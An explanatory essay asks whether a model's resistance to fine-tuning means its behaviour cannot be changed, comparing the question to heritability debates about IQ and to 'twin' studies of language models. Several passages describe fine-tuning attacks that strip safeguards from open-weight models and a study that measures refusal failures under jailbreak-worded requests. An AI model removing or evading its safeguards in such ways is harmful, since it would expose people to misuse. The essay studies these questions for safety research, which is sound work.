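# Does resistance to fine-tuning mean a model's behaviour cannot be changed?

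## What fine-tuning does, and what "cannot be changed" could mean

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its first and largest stage of training. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, declines certain requests and keeps to a certain tone. Some behaviours remain after training meant to remove them, and others disappear but return when somebody trains the model on something else. Researchers call such behaviours resistant, elastic or tamper-resistant, partly depending on whether they see the persistence as a problem or a benefit. Whether it follows that these behaviours cannot be changed depends on how training works and on what "cannot" means.

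### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model computes its output using its weights, a very long list of numbers that set how strongly the nodes of a network affect one another. Training adjusts these numbers. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next piece. It then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. Each such shift is called a step. A behaviour such as politeness comes from a great many weights acting together, not from its own line of code. Most of those weights also affect other behaviours, so it is hard to remove one behaviour without changing others.

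In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is called the base model. It will continue whatever text the user starts, whether a sermon, a recipe or a quarrel.

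Fine-tuning applies the same training method to a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the output it wants, such as good answers to questions, and the model learns to predict them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers and the developer supplies a score. The score may reflect people's preferences between answers or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable, along with anything else those answers have in common, even if nobody meant to reward it.

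Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged. For example, LoRA can supplement a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns with two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Their product has the same shape as the original table, and the model uses the sum of the product and the original. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in the thin tables, instead of the original table's roughly 16.8 million. This saves memory but restricts the changes that training can make to the table. When a study reports that a behaviour survived fine-tuning, it is worth checking whether the researchers trained all the weights or only an addition of this kind.

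The result of training also depends partly on chance. A number called the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same data but different seeds produce models with different weights and sometimes different behaviour. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeated the pretraining of five small models with nine new seeds each and found that the runs were mostly alike, with some outliers. Someone with only one run cannot tell whether it is an outlier.

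### One habit, followed through

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The models presumably learned the word and something of how people use it during pretraining, but their overuse of it came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI audited the reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

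During training, the habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Developers take some of these examples from models' own answers, so a habit rewarded in one stage of training can end up in the training data for a later stage.

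OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the text that the model receives before the user's request in Codex, its coding tool. This instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the model to mention goblins.

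With another random seed, the creatures might have been different (the search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons). A user with access to the weights could have trained a LoRA adapter on a few hundred plain answers, then removed it to restore the old model, including its habit.

Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) gives the usual standard: the model should behave as if it had never trained on the data to be forgotten, and should stay as useful as before on everything else. OpenAI does not describe any unlearning, but if it were used on the goblin habit, the model should explain a software bug as if it had never been rewarded for mentioning goblins, and still write fairy tales as well as before. Relearning is the return of the unlearned knowledge or behaviour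 under later training. If training on fifty playful answers that barely mentioned creatures were enough to bring the habit back strongly, that would suggest the unlearning had suppressed it but left its basis in the weights.

### The inference

Set out as an argument, the step from resistance to fixity is short:

1. A model showed behaviour B.
2. Somebody put the model through training T, which should have removed B.
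3. Afterwards the model still showed B, or B soon came back.
4. Therefore B cannot be changed.

Lines 1 to 3 report that a behaviour is still present after a stated amount and kind of training. Line 4 is a claim about any training that anyone might try. The goblins show how much these claims can differ. OpenAI's fix came too late for the training data of its next model, GPT-5.5. To an outsider in the spring of 2026, the habit could have looked impossible to remove, because OpenAI had withdrawn the Nerdy personality and yet GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, talked about goblins more than the previous model.

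Some people are hopeful when they conclude that a resistant model's behaviour cannot be changed, and others are worried. The hopeful version concerns safeguards, especially in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists making models more "tamper resistant" against harmful fine-tuning as a key goal. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented a method that simulates such attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. They write that "adversaries cannot remove" the resulting safeguards even after "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". This is a much smaller claim than that adversaries can never remove them.

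The fearful version of the claim is that a model's flaws cannot be changed. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an "inherent elasticity", a tendency to return towards what the model learned in pretraining, and report that it grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use stronger wording in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, where they write that "a model that cannot forget is a model that cannot be secured".

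Both reactions rest on the same kind of evidence, so either both should be justified or neither should. If surviving a few hundred steps of fine-tuning made a safeguard permanent, it would make a flaw permanent as well. Anyone who wants to change either one needs only one method that works, so a list of failed methods is reassuring or alarming only in proportion to how hard people have looked.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge a model has absorbed is hard to remove, but that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. These claims are compatible, since neither rules out change. The paper concludes that a practical defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

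### Survived, costly, impossible

At least three claims go under the name "cannot be changed", and they need very different support.

The weakest claim is that B survived this training. One careful run can establish it, but only for that model, that amount of training and, strictly speaking, that seed.

Saying that B is hard to change means that every method in a certain range needs at least some minimum number of examples or training steps, or amount of money. Failed attempts are evidence for this claim if they include good attempts by people who understood the obstacles. A method that needs less than the minimum would refute the claim, even if nobody had thought of trying it.

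Experiments cannot show that no training can change B, because however many attempts fail, there is always another dataset or learning rate (the size of each training step) to try. Showing this would require a proof that defines what counts as training.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) makes a similar distinction for safeguards. Under "strong" resistance, a model's measured harmfulness never exceeds the highest level the defender will accept, no matter how many steps of harmful training it undergoes. Under "weak" resistance, it need only stay within that level until the attacker's budget runs out. Even the strong form is narrower than "no training can change B", because the framework covers only supervised fine-tuning and excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch.

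### Why "cannot" needs conditions

There is a reason to leave those attackers out. Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can replace them with the weights of another model of the same design that lacks B. This removes B in the time it takes to copy the file. Random numbers would also remove B, but the model would then produce gibberish. In the loosest sense, then, everything about a model can be changed, and "B cannot be changed", without conditions, is false whatever B is.

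Researchers who build safeguards therefore assume limits on the attacker's resources. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an adversary who will not use a significant fraction of the computing that pretraining took, since with that much the adversary could train a model without safeguards. They also point out that overwriting the weights with noise would make a model perfectly tamper-resistant but useless. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, exclude attackers with the budget to train from scratch or to distil the model (train another model to imitate its outputs). They add that no known method definitively prevents further training of open weights.

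A claim that a behaviour "cannot" be changed is useful only if it states three things. The first is which interventions are allowed, where an intervention is any deliberate change to a model or its training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider fine-tuning, direct editing of weights, pruning (deleting some of them), merging with other models, distillation and several more. That list covers what outsiders can do with a downloaded model. The original developer can also filter the corpus and pretrain again, so it may easily be able to change a behaviour that no outsider can.

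Anyone who says a model's behaviour cannot be changed also has to state what resources a change would take, in whatever unit suits the case, and who would have to supply them. The amounts vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the resources for developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on the outputs of another.

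The last condition specifies which other abilities the model must keep. Without it, the noise trick counts as a success both for someone trying to keep a behaviour out and for someone trying to remove one. Malleability is therefore how much a behaviour changes under a stated set of interventions, with stated resources, while the model keeps those other abilities.

The strong-sounding claims become narrower and testable once their conditions are stated. Tamirisa and colleagues claim that a model can resist fine-tuning attacks while keeping its general abilities. They tested up to 26 attacks, within limits such as 500 steps. The survey by Shankar and colleagues describes an "inability to forget", but it defines true forgetting as equivalence to a model retrained without the unwanted data. Retraining therefore works by their own definition, although they call it computationally infeasible at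 the scale of billions of weights. Developers regularly pretrain new models but cannot afford to do so for every deletion request, so the survey's "cannot" means that retraining each time is too expensive.

### Is a replaced model a changed one?

Overwriting a model's weights with those of another model seems to replace the model rather than change it. The fact that this can be done should therefore not count as evidence that the original model's behaviour is malleable.

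It is unclear where changing a model ends and replacing it begins. Whether the change is gradual doesn't settle the question, because distillation can bring a model very close to a different one through ordinary small training steps. Another possible criterion is the amount of compute, which European law uses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act says that someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. But Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the underlying guidelines, adds that this threshold applies only to downstream actors. Further training by the original provider never counts as creating a new model. Two identical training runs could therefore be classified differently depending on which company did them. This means the threshold can't determine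 whether a model is still the same one, though it may be a sensible way to allocate legal duties.

The most workable way to tell a changed model from a replaced one is by how much of its other behaviour remains. It is natural to call the model changed if it loses B but keeps nearly everything else, and replaced if it loses everything. This criterion is the same as the condition about what must be preserved, so anyone who states that condition has already answered the objection.

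If any training thorough enough to remove a behaviour counted as producing a different model, B would be unchangeable, but so would every other behaviour. A defender of "cannot" might insist on this usage, but it leaves the word "change" with nothing to apply to. It would also fit poorly with how researchers judge unlearning. They use a model retrained without the unwanted data, which is clearly a replacement, as the standard. They count a method that needs less computation than retraining as successful to the extent that its result behaves like that replacement.

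## Why high heritability does not show that a trait is fixed

People who study human heredity have long argued over a similar inference, that a trait cannot change because it is highly heritable. Most of the argument has been about IQ, and it became heated in 1969, when the psychologist Arthur Jensen published *How Much Can We Boost IQ and Scholastic Achievement?* According to Lala and Feldman's *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024), Jensen used a high estimate of heritability to argue that society could not reduce the difference in average IQ between white and non-white Americans. Most geneticists severely criticised Jensen's article.

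In 1977 the London *Times* reported that a study of more than two thousand pairs of twins had found a large genetic influence on earnings. The psychologist Hans Eysenck applied the same reasoning to policy, telling the paper that the Royal Commission on the Distribution of Income and Wealth "might as well pack up". The economist Arthur Goldberger replied in 1979 that if the variation in eyesight turned out to be largely genetic, "the Royal Commission on the Distribution of Eyeglasses might as well pack up". Manski quotes the exchange in *Genes, Eyeglasses, and Social Policy* (2010) to show that basing policy on heritability estimates is absurd.

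Goldberger's joke works because glasses help people with poor sight, whatever the cause. How far this applies to other traits depends on what heritability measures.

### What heritability measures

In everyday speech, a heritable trait is one that parents pass on to their children. In genetics, heritability is a share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time. An organism's genotype is its set of genes, and its phenotype is the trait as it turns out, such as its height. The variance of the trait is the average squared distance from the population's mean. Heritability is the part of this variance that goes with differences in genotype, divided by the whole:

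heritability = V_G / V_P

Introductory accounts often add that V_P = V_G + V_E, where V_E is the variance that goes with differences in environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* warns that real populations rarely satisfy this equation, because it leaves out two terms. With them, it becomes:

V_P = V_G + V_E + V_G×E + 2 Cov(G,E)

V_G×E is the variance due to interaction between genotype and environment. It is above zero when the same change of environment affects some genotypes more than others, for example when a fertiliser helps one strain of maize and does nothing for another. Cov(G,E) is the covariance between genotype and environment, which is positive when favourable genes and favourable environments tend to occur together. If plants with genes for large size also root in richer soil, heights will vary more than they would if the plants were distributed among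 soils at random.

The ratio V_G / V_P is heritability in the broad sense. Breeders use a narrower version, which counts only the genetic variance that comes from gene variants each adding a fixed amount to the trait. They introduced it in the 1930s to predict how crops and livestock would respond to selection, and it does this well. If a farmer breeds only from plants that yield 10 grams more seed than average, and the offspring yield 3 grams more than average under the same conditions, the narrow heritability is 0.3.

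Researchers cannot breed people, so they compare relatives. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half. If both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same extent, a trait's heritability can be estimated by doubling the difference between its correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins. *Genetics and educational attainment* (Cesarini and Visscher, 2017) applies this method to Swedish brothers whom the army had tested at about 18. Scores for cognitive skills correlated at 0.822 between identical twins and 0.534 between fraternal twins, so the estimate is 2 × (0.822 − 0.534), or 58%. The estimate for height is 81%.

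Heritability can be calculated this way without knowing which genes or features of the environment matter, and the result differs between populations. *Genetics and intelligence differences*, a review of twin and adoption research, puts the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy, 40% in adolescence and 60% in adulthood, although people keep the same genes throughout. Block (1996) suggests in *How Heritability Misleads about Race* that heritability may rise because environments differ less among adults than among children. Some parents talk to their children constantly and others hardly at all, whereas adults in an industrial country live in much the same culture. When environments are more alike, genes account for a larger share of the variation. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer complains in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that people often repeat, then quickly forget, that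 heritability is a property of a trait in a given population and not of the trait itself.

### A trait that is 99% heritable and easy to change

A made-up example shows that heritability may be a poor guide to whether a trait can change. A population contains two genotypes, A and B, in equal numbers. Half of each live in environment 0 and half in environment 1, and nobody yet lives in environment 3.

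| | Environment 0 | Environment 1 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype A | 80 | 82 | 100 |
| Genotype B | 60 | 62 | 100 |

The mean score in the existing population is 71. Genotype A averages 81 and genotype B averages 61, each 10 points from the mean, so the genetic variance, V_G, is 100. The two environments average 70 and 72, each 1 point from the mean, so the environmental variance, V_E, is 1. There is no interaction, since environment 1 adds two points to both genotypes' scores, and no covariance, since both genotypes are equally common in each environment. Heritability is therefore 100/101, or about 0.99.

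Environment 3 raises B from 60 to 100 and closes the gap with A without changing anyone's genes, although anyone who had studied only this population might well conclude that B's low scores were permanent. If half of each genotype lived in environment 0 and half in environment 3, V_G would be 25 and V_P would be 275, so heritability would fall to 0.09. If everybody moved to environment 3, there would be no variation left, and the ratio would be undefined.

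Phenylketonuria is a real example from medicine. People with this inherited disorder cannot properly process phenylalanine, a component of ordinary protein, and without treatment it builds up and damages the brain. Nearly every normal diet contains plenty of phenylalanine, so differences in diet explain little about who develops the resulting disability. Sauce and Matzel (2018), in *The Paradox of Intelligence*, describe the disability as highly heritable, but a special diet prevents it. The diet corresponds to environment 3. Hardly anyone would eat it by chance, and doctors could design it only because they understood the biology.

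Manski also uses eyeglasses as an example. Suppose that one gene variant causes all nearsightedness and that nobody has glasses. The heritability of effective sight, meaning how well people see with whatever aids they have, is then exactly 1. A government deciding whether to hand out glasses needs to know how well people would see with them, and it cannot learn that from any data on a population without glasses.

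### Lewontin's argument

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticises the belief that a trait's heritability indicates how well an intervention would work. He points out that a simple change of environment can completely alter a trait with a heritability of 1.0. Otherwise, inborn errors of metabolism such as phenylketonuria would be incurable. He blames the mistake partly on the ambiguity of the word "heritability", but mainly on the practice of studying causes by dividing up variance.

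Genes and environment work together to produce a man's height, so nobody can say how many inches of it come from his genes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built. Even experienced writers forget this. Block quotes Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ and social class, telling a television interviewer that 60% heritability meant "60 percent of the IQ in any given person".

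Researchers therefore ask instead how much of the *difference* between people goes with differences in their genes. This question has an answer, but Lewontin says that researchers have substituted it for the original one "almost without noticing it". An analysis of variance deals with how far people are from their population's average, and does not show what happens to the trait itself when the environment changes, which is what someone planning an intervention wants to know.

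The answer to the new question also depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains, and in what proportions. In the example, heritability fell from 0.99 to 0.09 although every number in the table stayed the same. Lewontin also rejects a common interpretation, which he finds in Jensen's work, that the environmental variance is the variance that would remain if all genetic differences disappeared. In the population divided between environments 0 and 3, V_P is 275 and V_E is 225. If every A were replaced by a B, half the scores would be 60 and half would be 100, so removing all the genetic variation would raise the total variance from 275 to 400.

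A small V_E is ambiguous too. It may mean that the genotypes hardly react to their surroundings, or that the surroundings hardly differ. Genotypes C and D illustrate the problem:

| | Environment 0 | Environment 1 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype C | 80 | 82 | 86 |
| Genotype D | 60 | 62 | 66 |

In environments 0 and 1, C and D score exactly as A and B do, and their heritability is also 0.99, so no study of those two environments could tell the pairs apart. But moving from environment 1 to environment 3 raises B's score by 38 points and D's by only 4. More twins or better statistics would make the heritability estimate more precise, but they would not show how much environment 3 would change someone's score. To learn that, researchers would have to put someone in environment 3 or understand how the trait develops.

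Lewontin proposes studying the norm of reaction instead, which is the table or curve that gives each genotype's phenotype in each environment. Both tables above are norms of reaction. Someone planning an intervention needs the entry for the people concerned in the environment they would be moved to, but not the whole table.

Lewontin thought such tables were impossible to obtain for complex human traits, since nobody can raise the same person several times in different surroundings. They are easier to obtain for fruit flies, and he plots results from Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky, who took chromosomes from a wild population and measured how well larvae carrying each one survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most did much better at some temperatures than at others. Their curves crossed, so which of two genotypes survived better often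 depended on the temperature.

Some traits stay nearly the same over a certain range of conditions, whatever the genotype, but vary a great deal outside that range. Biologists call this canalisation. According to Lewontin, the range corresponds to the conditions that have been most common in the species' history. Observers who have seen a trait only in those conditions may therefore correctly report that it has been extremely stable, even though a less familiar environment would change it considerably.

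Lewontin allows that an analysis of variance can reveal how causes work in general, but only if their effects are additive, meaning that a given change of environment adds the same amount to every genotype. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the benefit of an improvement measured in one group will carry over to others. Lewontin rejects two common reasons for assuming additivity. He argues that its simplicity is no evidence for it, and that as a first approximation it holds only close to the population's average. Finding little interaction in the data is also weak evidence for additivity, because interaction can appear in some environments and not others. A and B show none in environments 0 and 1, but they do in environment 3.

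Even full additivity would not make a trait fixed. C and D are additive throughout the table, gaining two points with each step, and if the pattern continued, D would reach 100 in environment 20. Manski makes this point by assuming ideal conditions for heritability research, in which genetic and environmental factors add together as a matter of physical law, are both observable, and are uncorrelated. Heritability would still be 0 in a population of clones living in different environments, and 1 in a genetically mixed population sharing one environment. Neither number would help predict the effect of an environment that nobody in the population had experienced.

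### Heritable traits and genetically determined ones

Much of the inference's appeal comes from confusing two meanings of "genetic". Block calls a trait genetically determined if the genes cause it and it is bound to develop in any normal environment. This informal idea applies to individuals, whereas heritability concerns the causes of differences and makes sense only for a population.

The number of fingers on a human hand is genetically determined, but its heritability is very low because almost everyone has genes for five fingers, and most exceptions come from accidents or problems before birth. Wearing earrings, by contrast, had high heritability when only women wore them, because differences in wearing them matched a difference in chromosomes almost perfectly, although no gene makes anyone wear earrings. That heritability must have dropped when men started wearing them. Sauce and Matzel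 give the present-day example of the tendency to vote in elections, which has an estimated heritability of 0.53.

Block explains that the usual methods count an effect as genetic whenever a genetic difference lies somewhere in the chain of causes, even if the later links are social. He imagines a society that regularly beats red-haired children over the head. Red-haired identical twins would both have low IQs, even if they grew up in different families, and a twin study would count this as a genetic effect. The obvious remedy would be to stop the beatings, and high heritability would be no reason to expect that to fail. Cesarini and Visscher make a similar point about schools. Genes influence both concentration and time spent reading, but how much a child with poor concentration falls behind depends on how the schools work.

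Genetic determination is closer to what people mean by "fixed", but it still describes only how a trait develops in normal environments. The number of fingers a person is born with is about as genetically determined as any trait. Yet thalidomide, a drug that doctors once prescribed to pregnant women, caused many babies to be born with fewer than five fingers on a hand.

### Differences within groups and between them

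Jensen's critics also objected to his use of heritability to explain a gap between groups. Lewontin illustrated this objection in 1970 with a bag of genetically varied seed corn. Someone plants one handful in a uniformly good nutrient solution and another in a uniformly poor one. Within each group, every plant has the same environment, so all the differences in height are genetic and heritability is 100%. But the second group is stunted, and the gap between the groups comes entirely from the nutrients.

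The philosopher Neven Sesardic thinks the corn example refutes an argument Jensen never made. In *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science* (2000), he quotes Jensen agreeing that heritability within groups does not prove a genetic difference between them. On Sesardic's reading, Jensen first argued that high heritability within each group implies that an environmental difference would have to be enormous to explain the gap. He then tried to show from other data that no proposed environmental difference was large enough. James Flynn, who set out to prove Jensen wrong about the gap, understood the argument the same way.

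This correction is fair, because the corn example shows only that a purely environmental gap is possible, and Jensen claimed that one was implausible. But it does not show that his conclusion was right, because it leaves open whether high heritability implies that an environmental difference would have to be enormous. The answer depends on the arithmetic and the assumptions behind it, and it applies to attempts to raise scores as much as to gaps between groups.

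### The arithmetic, and the Dutch conscripts

IQ tests usually have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 15 points, so the variance is 225. If heritability is 0.8 and everything else is environmental, the environmental variance is a fifth of this, or 45, and the environmental standard deviation is about 6.7 points. Raising scores by 15 points through the environment would therefore take a shift of 2.2 environmental standard deviations. If the quality of environments follows a bell curve, only about one person in eighty has an environment that far above average.

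The calculation is sensitive to the heritability assumed. Block reports a version from *The Bell Curve*, which used 60%. *The Bell Curve* calculated that if the gap in scores were purely environmental, the average environment of black Americans would have to be at the sixth percentile of white environments, and judged this implausible. At 60% heritability, the environmental standard deviation is 9.5 points, so a 15-point gap is a shift of only 1.6 standard deviations.

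Average IQ scores in the Netherlands rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982. The evidence is unusually good because the Dutch gave a well-regarded test of reasoning with patterns to all 18-year-olds who passed a military medical examination, and the pass rate for that examination did not change. A population's genes do not change nearly enough in thirty years to explain such a rise, so the cause must have been environmental. Yet at a heritability of 0.8, 21 points is a shift of 3.1 environmental standard deviations. The average conscript of 1982 would have needed a better environment than about 999 in 1,000 of those in 1952. A heritability of 0.6 gives a result that is almost as hard to believe. Flynn calculated that 99% of the 1982 group would then have needed a better environment than the 1952 average.

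So the arithmetic makes a change that did happen look practically impossible. Since the sums are correct, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

One assumption that may be false is that the environment changed only in ways in which it already varied. The figure of 6.7 points measures the effect of differences among people of the same generation. As Lewontin's point about locality implies, an influence that affected nobody in 1952 and everybody in 1982 would add nothing to the variance in either year, however much it raised scores.

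The assumption that heritability captures only what genes do by themselves may also be wrong. The economist William Dickens and Flynn modelled how this could be so, and they explain the model using basketball in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (2001). A child whose genes make her slightly taller and quicker than her classmates enjoys the game more, practises more, gets into the school team and then receives coaching. Each improvement in her play brings her a better environment for basketball, which improves her play again. An identical twin growing up elsewhere would start with the same small advantage and probably end up in similar surroundings. A twin study would therefore count the effects of practice and coaching as genetic.

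As an invented example, suppose that a person's environment adds to her score 0.6 times the amount by which she usually scores above average. A genetic advantage of 4 points then adds 2.4 points through the environment, those points add another 1.44, and so on, until the total reaches 10 points, which is 2.5 times the original advantage. Brief luck does not last long enough to start this cycle, so it counts only once. If lasting genetic advantages have a standard deviation of 5.4 points before multiplication and luck has one of 6.7, heritability is 0.8, as before. But a lasting improvement for everyone now needs to add only 6 points directly to raise scores by 15, and 8.4 points to match the Dutch rise. The same heritability is therefore compatible with an environment more than twice as powerful as the first calculation suggested.

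Flynn and Dickens add a social multiplier. When television made basketball popular, more people played, and a few learned to shoot with either hand. Others had to copy them to keep up, which raised the standard again. They believe something similar happened with the skills that IQ tests measure, as jobs, leisure and family conversation came to demand more abstract thinking. They admit nobody knows for certain what set off the rise in scores. Their model shows that high heritability and large environmental gains can coexist, but it doesn't establish that the Dutch gains came about this way.

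The model could also explain why the IQ gains from enrichment programmes for young children often fade after the children leave. While the programme lasts, it replaces part of the child's usual environment. When it ends, the child returns to surroundings that match her earlier performance, and her scores fall. If this is right, the fading is evidence that a temporary change of environment has a temporary effect, but it does not show that a lasting change would fail as well.

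Researchers can also skip heritability and directly measure an intervention's effect, which is what an education minister would want to know. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* cites estimates that an extra year of school adds a modest 1 to 5 points to IQ, a trait with a heritability of around 0.6. Some of the evidence comes from countries that changed how long children had to stay at school, and some from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for a school year.

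### The inference that survives

Few researchers now defend the claim that a highly heritable trait is fixed. The economist Bruce Sacerdote (2009) wrote that economists largely accept that heritability does not indicate whether an intervention is worthwhile, and that many or most behavioural geneticists probably do too. In *Addressing genetic essentialism*, Byrne and Olson (2023) call the idea that heritable characteristics are immutable scientifically flawed, and urge their fellow behavioural geneticists to challenge it in their papers. Their appeal suggests that the idea persists. In *Behavior Genetic Revanchism*, Turkheimer points out that both a journalist and the behavioural geneticists she interviewed confused high heritability with low malleability.

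Low heritability does not make a trait easy to change either, as Cesarini and Visscher point out. Nearly all the variation in how many fingers people have is environmental, but no policy will make anyone grow an extra finger.

A post on the economics site Econlib (2011) makes a more careful claim. It accepts the point about eyeglasses but adds that high heritability does show that "existing treatments in a population make little difference". This is true of A and B as long as they stay in environments 0 and 1, where no reassignment can raise anyone by more than two points. Giving the other Bs what the luckier Bs already have would therefore help them very little.

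Sesardic (1998), in *Genes and Malleability*, criticises three arguments that genetic differences are as easy to eliminate as environmental ones. There is at least one practical reason to doubt that they are. If two groups differ because one has better schools, the remedy already exists and can be extended to the other group, but if they differ because of their genes, somebody may first have to invent a remedy, as doctors did for phenylketonuria. Sauce and Matzel, who think intelligence is quite malleable, agree that when no ordinary environment affects a trait, an intervention may still be possible but will be much harder to find or carry out.

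Heritability may also help in choosing between measures. In *The use of heritability in policy development*, Collins replies to Manski that a government may want to compare glasses with other measures, such as preventing poor sight. If differences in children's reading habits or lighting explained almost none of the variation in eyesight, spending the money on glasses would be sensible.

The claim about existing environments needs two qualifications. The first is that it applies only to common environments. Suppose that 1% of each genotype in the example already lived in environment 3, with the rest divided equally between 0 and 1. Heritability would still be about 0.90. A treatment that raised B by nearly 40 points would exist in the population, but it would add little to the variance because so few people had it. So giving everyone a rare environment could make a very large difference,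 even though moving people among the common ones makes little.

The other qualification is that when people with different genes receive different treatment, a high heritability may partly measure the effect of the treatment. In the days when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable. The relevant treatment was bringing a child up as a girl, which was extremely common, and bringing boys up the same way would presumably have changed how many men wore earrings. The same goes for Block's red-haired children and the basketball player's coaching.

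Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, attributes the disagreement between Lewontin and Sesardic partly to their different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes. That seems right about malleability. If a trait is highly heritable, people's genes do not affect which environments they get, and the common environments affect different genotypes in much the same way, then moving people among those environments will change the trait very little. We cannot infer from this how a rare or new environment would affect the trait. To find out, someone has to try that environment or understand how the trait develops.

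## Twin and adoption studies of language models

Researchers have begun to use designs resembling twin and adoption studies to identify the sources of differences between language models. Two such studies trace much of the difference to pretraining, but both also contain evidence that fine-tuning can still do much to change the behaviours concerned.

### Models that share a pretraining run

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two models pretrained separately on the same data, then given the same safety training, would refuse the same harmful requests. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models built from 25 data recipes. A recipe is a corpus plus the choices of how to filter it and mix its sources. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different seeds, for a total of 75 base models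 of about a billion weights each.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned every base model twice, with different seeds, to get 150 models. They used the same data each time, about 866,000 examples, including 110,800 safety examples from which the models learned what to refuse. They then gave all the models 3,212 harmful requests worded to get round their safety training, and sampled 20 answers to each request from each model. An automatic judge decided which answers were refusals.

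Each model has a profile of 3,212 numbers, one for each request, showing how often it failed to refuse. The researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of models, after correcting for the chance variation in a sample of 20 answers. They call two models "MZ twins", after monozygotic (identical) twins, if both come from the same pretraining run.

| What the two models share, besides fine-tuning data | Average correlation of profiles |
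|---|---|
| The pretraining run ("MZ twins") | 0.984 |
| The data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The three kinds of pair ranked in this order in all 25 recipes. Sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.173, while sharing a recipe raised it by only 0.032. The researchers had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the seed.

The profiles show which requests a model fails to refuse. How often it fails overall is a separate question, and here the recipe mattered more. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in the overall rate as follows:

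| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run, within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The two pretraining shares add up to 81%, which someone could report as the "heritability" of failure to refuse. The intervals are wide, but interpreting the figure is a more serious problem.

The comparison with identical twins is loose. To find out whether models resemble each other because they share a seed or because they share a run, the researchers pretrained one base model twice more from its own seed, with the same starting weights and order of data. The profiles of models built on these reruns correlated at 0.844 on average with one another and with the original's. For the same recipe, the average correlation was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between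 models from the same run. Graphics chips do not carry out large calculations in exactly the same way every time, and in a test the weights of runs with the same seed differed after one step. Over a full run, such small differences grew until the rerun's weights were nearly as far from the original's as those of a run with another seed.

Human identical twins start with the same genes and then develop separately, so they are more like the reruns than like the "MZ twins". The "MZ twin" models shared all of their pretraining, which took about 745 hours of chip time, and were trained separately only during fine-tuning, which took about 30. They are more like two copies of an adult who take the same short course with the lessons in a different order, so it is not surprising that they turned out almost the same.

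### How little the fine-tuning varied

The fine-tuning seed changed only the order of the examples, so the 19% in the table measures the effect of that order, not the effect of fine-tuning on different examples. This is like studying only environments 0 and 1 in the made-up example of genotypes A and B.

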